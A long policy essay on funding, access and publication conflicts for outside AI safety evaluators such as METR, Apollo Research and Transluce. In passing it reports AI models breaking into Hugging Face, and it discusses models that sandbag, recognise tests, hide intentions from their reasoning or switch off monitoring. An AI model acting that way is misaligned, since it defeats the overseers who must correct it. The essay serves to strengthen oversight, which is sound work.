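METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, described an earlier policy under which METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, and kept these gifts below half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses all such gifts, even those that an employee only directs.

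The stricter policy has not left METR short of money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It lists among its supporters The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Having many donors protects an evaluator better than having one, provided that one or two of them do not supply most of the money. Donations do not replace free access to developers' models, which METR needs for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

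Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, according to its *Support us* page. OpenAI funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, about six weeks after publishing the benchmark, and later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI relies on philanthropy, which its *We are committed to transparency* presents as a safeguard of its independence. Apollo Research favours paying evaluators fairly, as established industries pay theirs.

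The largest sums are in the partnership with Accenture that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money is for building capacity in the field and is not simply an audit fee.

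Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, neither of which yet provides it. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this in the announcement, but the admission does not make Accenture any less dependent.

Accenture is also a customer and business partner of Anthropic. Stanciuc noted that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help other companies adopt Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI the week before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Accenture therefore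 does not depend on Anthropic alone, but it earns money when businesses trust these models, and a damning report on Claude could damage a product that its consultants recommend.

In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had jointly marketed consulting services with PeopleSoft, a software company whose books it audited. By that standard, the Accenture partnership would be hard to consider independent, regardless of the quality of Faculty's work.

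OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

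Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. Still, a possible purchase can influence a whole firm as a job offer can influence one evaluator, because the owners may hope for a second bid. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also backs Goodfire and so has a financial interest in one of OpenAI's assessors. The hope of a bid could bias Goodfire towards OpenAI and Anthropic's backing could bias it against OpenAI, and a reader cannot tell whether the two cancel out.

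The problem is less serious in Goodfire's case because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It becomes a problem if the public counts Goodfire as one of four independent checks on the company.

### Equity, revenue and cooling-off periods

Rules on conflicts of interest usually start with shares. An evaluator who owns part of a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the developer's value. The rule has to cover staff as well as the organisation, because people who move from a developer to an evaluator may keep their old shares. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also includes bonuses tied to an AI company's financial performance, which create the same incentive. In Goodfire's case, the investment went the other way,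 from a developer to the evaluator. A complete rule would cover investment in both directions, including investment by the developer's rivals.

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much a firm can depend on fees from one client. If a listed client accounts for more than 15% of a firm's total fees two years running, another accountant has to review the audit before the firm gives its opinion. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

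Such a limit would affect AI evaluators unevenly. A specialist firm that earned $5 million of its $20 million annual revenue from one developer would be at 25%, well over the limit, and might have only two or three other possible clients for the work. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's average $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of the total. Yet Faculty, where the evaluators work, could depend on Anthropic for much of its business. The limit would have to apply to the unit that does the evaluation, or large consultancies would always pass. It would also have to count sales that depend on the developer's products, because Accenture may earn more from helping businesses use Claude than from testing it.

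Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work, in either direction. An evaluator who cannot join the developer for a year or two has less reason to please it, and someone who has just left a developer should not review safeguards they helped build. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. To oversee auditors, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

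The cooling-off rule in American accounting penalises both the audit firm and its client. If a company hires a member of its audit team into a senior financial post within a year, the firm can no longer audit that company. This is a serious inconvenience for a listed company, which must have an auditor. A developer whose models are evaluated voluntarily would lose much less by hiring its evaluator's best people, and might even be glad to see the evaluation end. Until outside evaluation is compulsory, the restriction probably has to come from the evaluator's employment contracts or from a promise by the developer not to recruit the evaluator's staff. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

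Long cooling-off periods make hiring harder, because few people can do this work. Barnes said METR's recruiting was limited partly by its fundraising, at a time when pay at AI companies was rising steeply. A researcher who must promise not to work for any developer for two years gives up a good deal of money, and some would refuse the job. A narrower rule would bar researchers only from joining developers they had personally assessed, but they could then take what they learned to a competitor.

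### Four ways to pay

There are four main sources of money for an evaluator, and each tends to bring its own way of choosing one.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The evaluator can lose a client by criticising it |
| Philanthropists | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to admit | METR at Anthropic | Donors may have ties to developers, and their money does not buy entry |
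| A levy on developers, through a pool | The body that runs the pool | The Gujarat trial paid and assigned auditors from a pool | Whoever controls the pool controls the evaluators |
| The state | A government body | Britain's AI Security Institute | Governments have their own interests in AI |

**The developer pays.** This arrangement can start at once, and the company whose product creates the risk bears the cost of checking it. The evidence from bond ratings suggests what can go wrong when an evaluator's customer is also the subject of its evaluation. A developer could reduce the problem without waiting for a law by letting independent directors choose the evaluator, as listed companies do, and committing the money for a fixed term that it cannot cut short. Anthropic and Accenture have a five-year horizon, but an expectation of investing $1 billion is much weaker than a contract that continues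 after a bad report. Toward the end of any fixed term, the evaluator would also start to think about renewal.

**Philanthropists pay.** An evaluator with enough donations can keep working without any one company's cooperation, and can study questions that no company would pay for. But much of the money for AI safety comes from people with links to the industry. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, as SE Gyges pointed out in criticising METR's finances. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at Anthropic. These links do not prove that a donor has asked for a gentler report. However, a bar on gifts from company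 employees does not cover donors whose fortunes include company shares. To extend the bar to them, an evaluator would have to ask its large donors what they own.

Donors can also bias an evaluator toward finding danger. Someone who gives money because they fear AI may prefer alarming results, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger could have trouble raising more money. It is also odd that charitable money pays to check the products of some of the richest companies in the world.

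Under a pooled levy, each developer pays into a fund that assigns and pays the evaluators. The amount a developer owes would not depend on what its evaluator found. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on companies with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's donors pledged in the first part of 2026.

How evaluators are assigned matters more than whether developers' fees are pooled. If developers pay into a fund but still pick from its list, they can keep choosing lenient evaluators. A pure lottery would prevent that, but each new evaluator would need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. A sensible compromise would be to draw the evaluator by lot from those qualified and free of conflicts, and appoint it for a single, non-renewable term of perhaps three years. It would have time to get to know the company and, apart from a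 possible later job there, nothing to gain from pleasing it. Its successor would inherit its files, and the same prospect gave Chinese audit partners a reason to be careful.

The body that runs the pool would be powerful, and if the companies that pay the levy sat on its board, they could jointly influence evaluations, as each had done alone, by setting narrow qualifications or small budgets. The companies would also have to agree to the pool or be forced into it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar arrangement for credit rating agencies, in which a board would assign agencies to certain complex securities so that issuers could no longer shop around for favorable ratings. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and no such board was created.

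A government can pay for evaluations that are unprofitable for years, and it doesn't need developers' business. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* favours more federal support for independent auditing in the United States. The agency, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, suggests providing research money, data sets, computing power and help with access. It also wants the government to build evaluation skills in case private auditors prove inadequate.

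Governments buy AI models, want their national companies to win, and may need a particular model for defence. A minister who has just praised a developer's new data centre will not welcome a report that the developer's next model should be delayed. State evaluators also answer to people who can cut their budget or replace their director, and a change of government can lead to either. Multi-year grants to outside evaluators, awarded by an independent panel, would give some protection. Britain's AI Security Institute supports METR as well as testing models itself, so if ministers pressured the institute, METR's other donors could keep at least one evaluator running that did not answer to ministers.

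## How developers control what evaluators can see

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can study only what the developer lets it see. Developers usually limit access for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, saving staff time, and preventing the theft of a powerful model, which could do great harm. But each limit also affects what an evaluator is likely to find, and most make a favourable result more likely.

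If an evaluator fails to find a dangerous ability, the developer's case for release grows stronger, even if the model has the ability and the evaluator lacked the means to bring it out. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that wider access would make these false negatives rarer. They also expect fewer false alarms, since an evaluator with enough time can rerun a test before reporting a surprising result.

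### Which version of the model

A model changes throughout training, so a result for one snapshot may not hold for the next. Suppose a model becomes good at finding software flaws in its last two weeks of training. An evaluator with only an earlier snapshot would correctly report that that snapshot was poor at this, but readers would assume the report described the product they were using.

OpenAI first shared early snapshots with evaluators for GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave evaluators both early snapshots and the final launch candidates for its 2025 model o3. An early snapshot gives evaluators time to develop their tests, and a final candidate lets them check whether the results still hold.

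METR tried to separate its assessment from launches by designing an exercise it could repeat at intervals, regardless of what companies were releasing. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models at the time, along with their raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers). Under this design, a developer can't choose which launch to open to outsiders, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the developer has no stronger model.

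### With or without safeguards

A developer can give evaluators the version of the model that customers will get, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests and has filters that block some of what the training misses. It can also give them a "helpful only" version without these protections. Suppose the unprotected model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the protected one completes 5. An evaluator with only the protected version could not tell how much of the low score was due to weak hacking skills and how much to strong safeguards. The score of 60 would be the relevant one if someone later found a way around the safeguards, or stole the model and removed them.

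An evaluator that can train the model further may be able to remove its refusals. Without that right or a helpful-only version, which is built not to refuse requests, the evaluator has to get past the safeguards with clever prompts, and its estimate of the danger depends on how well it does this. Developers are understandably nervous about sharing a model that will help with anything. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use one for a cyberattack. Running the unprotected version on the developer's own machines and logging every request would reduce that risk while still allowing the test.

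### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model, including the internal signals it produces while running, and retrain it.

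The level of access matters most when a model fails a test. An evaluator who sees only the answer can't easily tell whether the model is unable to do the task or is holding back. The chain of thought may show which, if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research gives this as one reason why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. Examining the model's internal signals could help reveal such behaviour.

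Probabilities can reveal behaviour that would otherwise take many attempts to see. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, ten attempts will probably produce none, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities may see the 2% directly. Developers guard the probabilities because they can also help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues favour letting evaluators analyse the probabilities through a controlled interface, without holding a copy of the model.

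### How many days

In Charnock and colleagues' classification, the time evaluators get with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A short deadline limits how many times an evaluator can run a test, which makes rare behaviour harder to detect. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one of every 1,000 tasks on average. The chance of seeing no attempt in n independent runs is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 74% for 300 runs and about 5% for 3,000. An evaluator with time for only 300 runs would therefore most likely report, truthfully, that it had seen no attempts. A cap on requests per hour has the same effect as a shorter deadline.

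Deadlines also affect which tests an evaluator chooses. An evaluator with three days will mostly run tests it already has, and the developer may have run similar ones. New tests take time to write and debug, and they are the most likely to reveal something the developer missed. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked time to develop the necessary experiments, but a less careful evaluator might have run its old tests and reported a clean result. Longer access requires the developer to assign staff to supervise the work and may delay a launch.

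### Which documents and which employees

Many risks depend on what a company does with a model as well as on the model itself. Apollo Research's examples include whether monitoring covers every internal use and how the company responds to worrying signs. Testing the model won't reveal that monitoring covers only half of the company's internal use. An evaluator needs records to find that out, and the developer usually decides which ones to share. A reviewer who gets a polished safety argument but not the incident log may judge the argument sound because nothing in it is false.

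Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they "help you find your blind spots." If the developer picks which employees the evaluator talks to, it will naturally pick those who know the subject best, who are often the people who built the safeguards and believe in them. Even without coaching anyone, the developer may leave out an engineer whose objections to those safeguards were overruled.

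Internal messages can fill some of that gap because they record doubts that never reached a formal document. But they also contain private matters and much else unrelated to safety, so developers have a better reason to withhold them than to withhold safety reports.

### Which evaluator staff

A developer that approves individual evaluators, as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI requires, can affect the results even if it never rejects a critic. Suppose an evaluation organization proposes six people and the developer rejects one on security grounds, perhaps because of past work for a competitor. If that person was the team's only specialist in attacks on monitoring, the other five will do less of that work and more of what they know better. A right to propose a replacement with the same skills would protect the organization better than a right to complain.

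Security justifies some screening. Charnock and colleagues note that people who examine several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a real concern because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper suggests protections already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and access limited to what each person's task requires. It concludes that developers can probably manage the risks. Anthropic already trusts thousands of employees with internal information, so giving six evaluators access adds little to the risk of a leak unless they also examine a competitor.

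### Grading the access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, time and information, but does not specify what that means for a given model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the code.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Matching standard in the code | When it might be enough |
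|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | "The state of the art" | A model with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

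The matches are the paper's own interpretation and are expected to change over time. Under this interpretation, a company could describe its access as best practice while giving evaluators the lowest of the three levels. The paper reserves the highest level partly for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation, which are also the cases where a false negative would do the most harm.

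Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit can give its readers. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers the company's risks as a whole. Auditors assume progressively less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers in general to begin at AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

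They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a good audit currently assumes that the company is not systematically deceiving its auditors. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and how openly it reports the terms of its work. The evaluator must have enough access to assess the characteristics it is evaluating. This is a sensible test, because an evaluator that measures a model's biology knowledge does not need to see the company's computing budget. But a developer can also meet it by narrowing the evaluation's scope. If an evaluator cannot see how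 staff use a model internally, the two sides can agree to leave out internal use, and the evaluator's access then counts as sufficient. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

### Assurances in place of access

A developer that will not give evaluators access to something can sometimes make a statement about it instead. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it drew up an assurance checklist of what it needed to know before it could trust its own test results, and OpenAI supplied information about those items. For instance, METR wanted to know whether the model differed from earlier ones in a way that would make METR's tests misleading. It also needed to know whether training could have taught the model to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought, because METR read that reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately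 underperforming.

Such a checklist takes the developer little effort and protects its secrets. It also puts the company on record, so a false answer could embarrass it later. But METR had to take the answers largely on trust, and an employee may give a wrong answer in good faith. A checklist also covers only the questions the evaluator thought of.

During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, Anthropic corrected its answer about the model's written reasoning only after METR asked for details. If Anthropic had only filled in a checklist, the first answer would probably have stood. A checklist would be safer if a named person signed each answer after consulting the team that did the work, and if the company had to correct any answer that later proved wrong.

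Reviewing a written safety argument can replace some testing, but the reviewer then depends on facts that the company collected. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but had much less chance to discover evidence that nobody at Anthropic had thought to gather.

### The programmes of autumn 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers came under pressure to give outside evaluators access. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), but it had not yet announced who the assessors were.

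Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI's four agreements followed on 16 November.

| Programme | What it assesses | Models and records | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people, ongoing | Risks from the company's models and from AI that speeds up its research | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can end the access |
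| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Evaluators may talk freely only with pre-approved employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with chains of thought, past transcripts and safety arguments | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more |
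| METR at OpenAI: two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and the monitoring of models | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first assessment covers only the selected run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI: embedded researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training | The inner workings of models | The findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The six METR staff at Anthropic have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The size of that gap is a good measure of success because it depends on what the evaluators learn rather than how many documents they receive.

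METR's first report from inside Anthropic suggests that evaluators can see much more without reaching clear answers. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to put it together. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

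OpenAI gave each assessor a narrower task. METR's first assessment there concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and choose its experiments within that run. This freedom would not help METR find a problem in a different run.

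If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches an evaluator from Apollo Research, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that a process exists for getting formal statements about things they learn informally. But when an evaluator asks to speak to a particular engineer, the company learns what the evaluator is curious about. An employee with a concern may also prefer to say nothing if management will be told first.

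None of OpenAI's four assessors can read staff messages on the company's internal Slack, according to Von Arx. She also thought that only two of the assessors were really allowed to talk to employees.

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disagreements go first to a contact person at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee if the earlier steps do not settle it. The committee is further from product launches than the executives are, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment. A two-week dispute would also take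 up a third of the pilot.

### OpenAI's pledge and the dispute with Apollo Research

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and asked readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so he knew how such work ran, but he was also in open dispute with the company.

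OpenAI defended the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The industry has no agreed standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, but it is not binding. Even without a standard, "employee-like access" is a fairly clear phrase. OpenAI could have compared an assessor's permissions with those of its own safety staff, as Anthropic did with its risk assessment team, and explained each difference. Starting small is a reasonable way to work out security and supervision, and a company that had never hosted outsiders might well do it badly at full scale,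 but critics would have had less to object to if Altman had promised a pilot.

Apollo Research had said publicly from the start that the terms of its pilot with OpenAI fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

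The dispute is easier to judge against the claims that Apollo Research set out to check. These concern scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer must be able to say with confidence: training did not reward the model for undermining its developers' control, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it while staff were using it internally, and any plan to do so would be visible in the model's reasoning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adopts the same four areas for its work at OpenAI.

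Access to one part of one model's training could support a limited version of the first claim. An evaluator could look for rewards that favoured deception in that part but could not rule them out in the rest. Assessing the third claim requires records of how staff used the model after training, so examining the training data, however carefully, would not settle it. In a memo, Nightingale similarly judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo Research was supposed to assess. Access this limited would fail the test in AEF-1 even if nobody had promised employee-like access.

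Chen referred to initial access, so OpenAI may add more later. But OpenAI had promised several models, monitoring records and flagged behaviour for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, the company was offering less than it had announced under three weeks earlier. The talks were continuing when the dispute became public, and Apollo Research may still get what it expected.

Chen's complaint about public pressure also shows why it can be awkward for evaluators to use a right to disclose limits. An evaluator that speaks up during negotiations may annoy the people who decide on its access, while one that waits for its final report loses the chance to improve that access. Meinke's statement is at least an example of an embedded evaluator publicly criticising its host early on.

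### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, he cited a precedent from banking. In the United States, teams of government examiners work on the premises of the largest banks for much of the year. They read internal reports as they appear, meet managers regularly and can pursue a question across departments. An examiner who sees the same risk report every month will notice when a number disappears from it, which someone who visits once a year may miss.

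Examiners can work inside a bank without seeing all of it. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by one of its investment offices. According to press reports, about a hundred federal examiners worked at the bank at the time, but none were stationed in that office. An AI evaluator assigned to a single training run could similarly miss a disaster elsewhere at the company.

Examiners who are close to the companies they oversee can also become too lenient. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described a culture in which supervisors deferred to banks and employees were afraid to contradict their superiors.

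In a later case, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and alleged that her superiors at the Fed pressed her to soften the finding. The Fed fired her after about seven months and denied that the finding was the reason. A court later dismissed her lawsuit. Staff at an AI evaluator could face similar pressure from within if the person who negotiates access with the developer also edits the findings. Giving the two jobs to different people would be a simple precaution.

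The best statistical evidence concerns a related kind of closeness. American state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, so their ratings can be compared fairly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the paper found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. The study did not test whether being stationed inside a bank makes an examiner lenient, so the evidence for that danger comes mostly from interviews and individual cases.

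Bank examiners can also legally demand a bank's records, and lying to them can be a crime. Their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiners over a finding it dislikes. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, which, as SE Gyges objected, can revoke whatever authority it has given. If supervisors with such powers can become deferential, evaluators without them have more reason to be careful.

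AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR and OpenAI's assessors can publish at least part of their findings, which may embarrass a developer into fixing a problem that they can't order it to fix.

Bank regulators try to limit capture by rotating staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaces the head of each large bank's examination team about every five years. METR's staff at Anthropic could follow a similar rule, with a shorter period because AI companies change faster, and with some overlap so that new staff can learn from those who are leaving. Transluce has the opposite problem at OpenAI, where its pilot lasts six weeks. Its staff are unlikely to grow too close to the company in that time, but they may only just have learned which records to ask for when the pilot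 ends.

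## What evaluators may publish

AI evaluators cannot order a developer to change anything, so their influence depends largely on what they publish. The contract that grants them access usually gives the developer some control over their report.

A developer may hold a publication veto, which lets it stop the report, or a redaction right, which lets it remove information. It may also check the report for accuracy, prolong that check, or bar the report from covering a whole subject. These powers have legitimate uses, because a draft may contain a working attack or a mistake, but a developer can also use any of them to hide an unfavourable finding.

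### Vetoes and silent exits

A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may write more gently if it knows the company can stop the whole report. Anthropic could have blocked the October 2026 review in which Jurkovic and colleagues criticised its risk report but, to its credit, let the review appear intact. This case is weak evidence of how often developers block reviews, because a blocked review may leave no public trace.

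Drug trials show how misleading the published record can become when companies influence what appears in it. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator with the versions in medical journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 48 of 51 trials had succeeded, while the regulator counted 38 of 74.

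OpenAI's contracts with external assessors in 2025 gave it something close to a veto over what they published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes a clause that requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published after going through it. But the clause does not limit OpenAI to particular grounds for refusing approval.

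METR removed the need for company approval in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. However, METR let each company withdraw silently until the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private draft could have withdrawn, and readers might never have known that it had taken part. METR could prevent silent withdrawals by naming the participants before testing starts, when nobody knows the results, so that any company that left afterwards would have to explain why.

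### What a developer may remove

The effect of a redaction right depends mainly on the permitted grounds. "Non-public information" covers nearly everything that an embedded evaluator goes inside a company to learn. Suppose an evaluator discovers that monitoring covers only half of a company's internal AI use. Because that finding is non-public, the company could remove it and leave a sentence saying that the evaluator had examined the monitoring.

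A closed list of grounds for deletion would make this harder. It might allow a developer to remove only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The developer would have to give a ground for each deletion and, where it could, suggest a less revealing wording, such as "monitoring leaves large gaps". Someone outside the company would need to settle disputes, because otherwise the developer would decide how far each ground extends.

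Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI do not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This prevents the most blatant abuse, but the word "merely" still allows OpenAI to redact an unfavourable finding for another reason. Most unfavourable findings about a company's internal practices also contain confidential information, so a company that wanted to hide one could usually cite confidentiality.

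An outsider can check whether redactions are justified. In March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR concluded that the drawbacks of publishing them would have outweighed the benefit to the public (METR, 2026).

A review of redactions can miss evidence that was never in the public document. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. For an updated review, METR (2026) received a private supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and details of the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this material out of the public report, and readers could not check whether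 it provided the missing support. A developer can avoid conspicuous redactions by putting awkward evidence in a second document, so whoever reviews the redactions should also review what the public report omits.

### What employees say in conversation

An evaluator working inside a company also learns things that aren't in any document. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, the evaluator can seek an attestation, a formal statement by the company confirming what the evaluator learned informally.

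Attestation protects the company and the evaluator from rumour, since the engineer may have misremembered and the company can less easily deny a fact it has confirmed. But it also lets the company keep the fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it, or weaken the published claim by confirming only something narrower, such as "brief interruptions to one monitoring system".

The company should therefore have to answer within a fixed time. If the company refuses, the evaluator should be able to report that it asked for confirmation on a given subject and did not get it. The evaluator could also ask for the underlying log, which would be better evidence than either the engineer's memory or the company's statement.

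### Accuracy checks and delay

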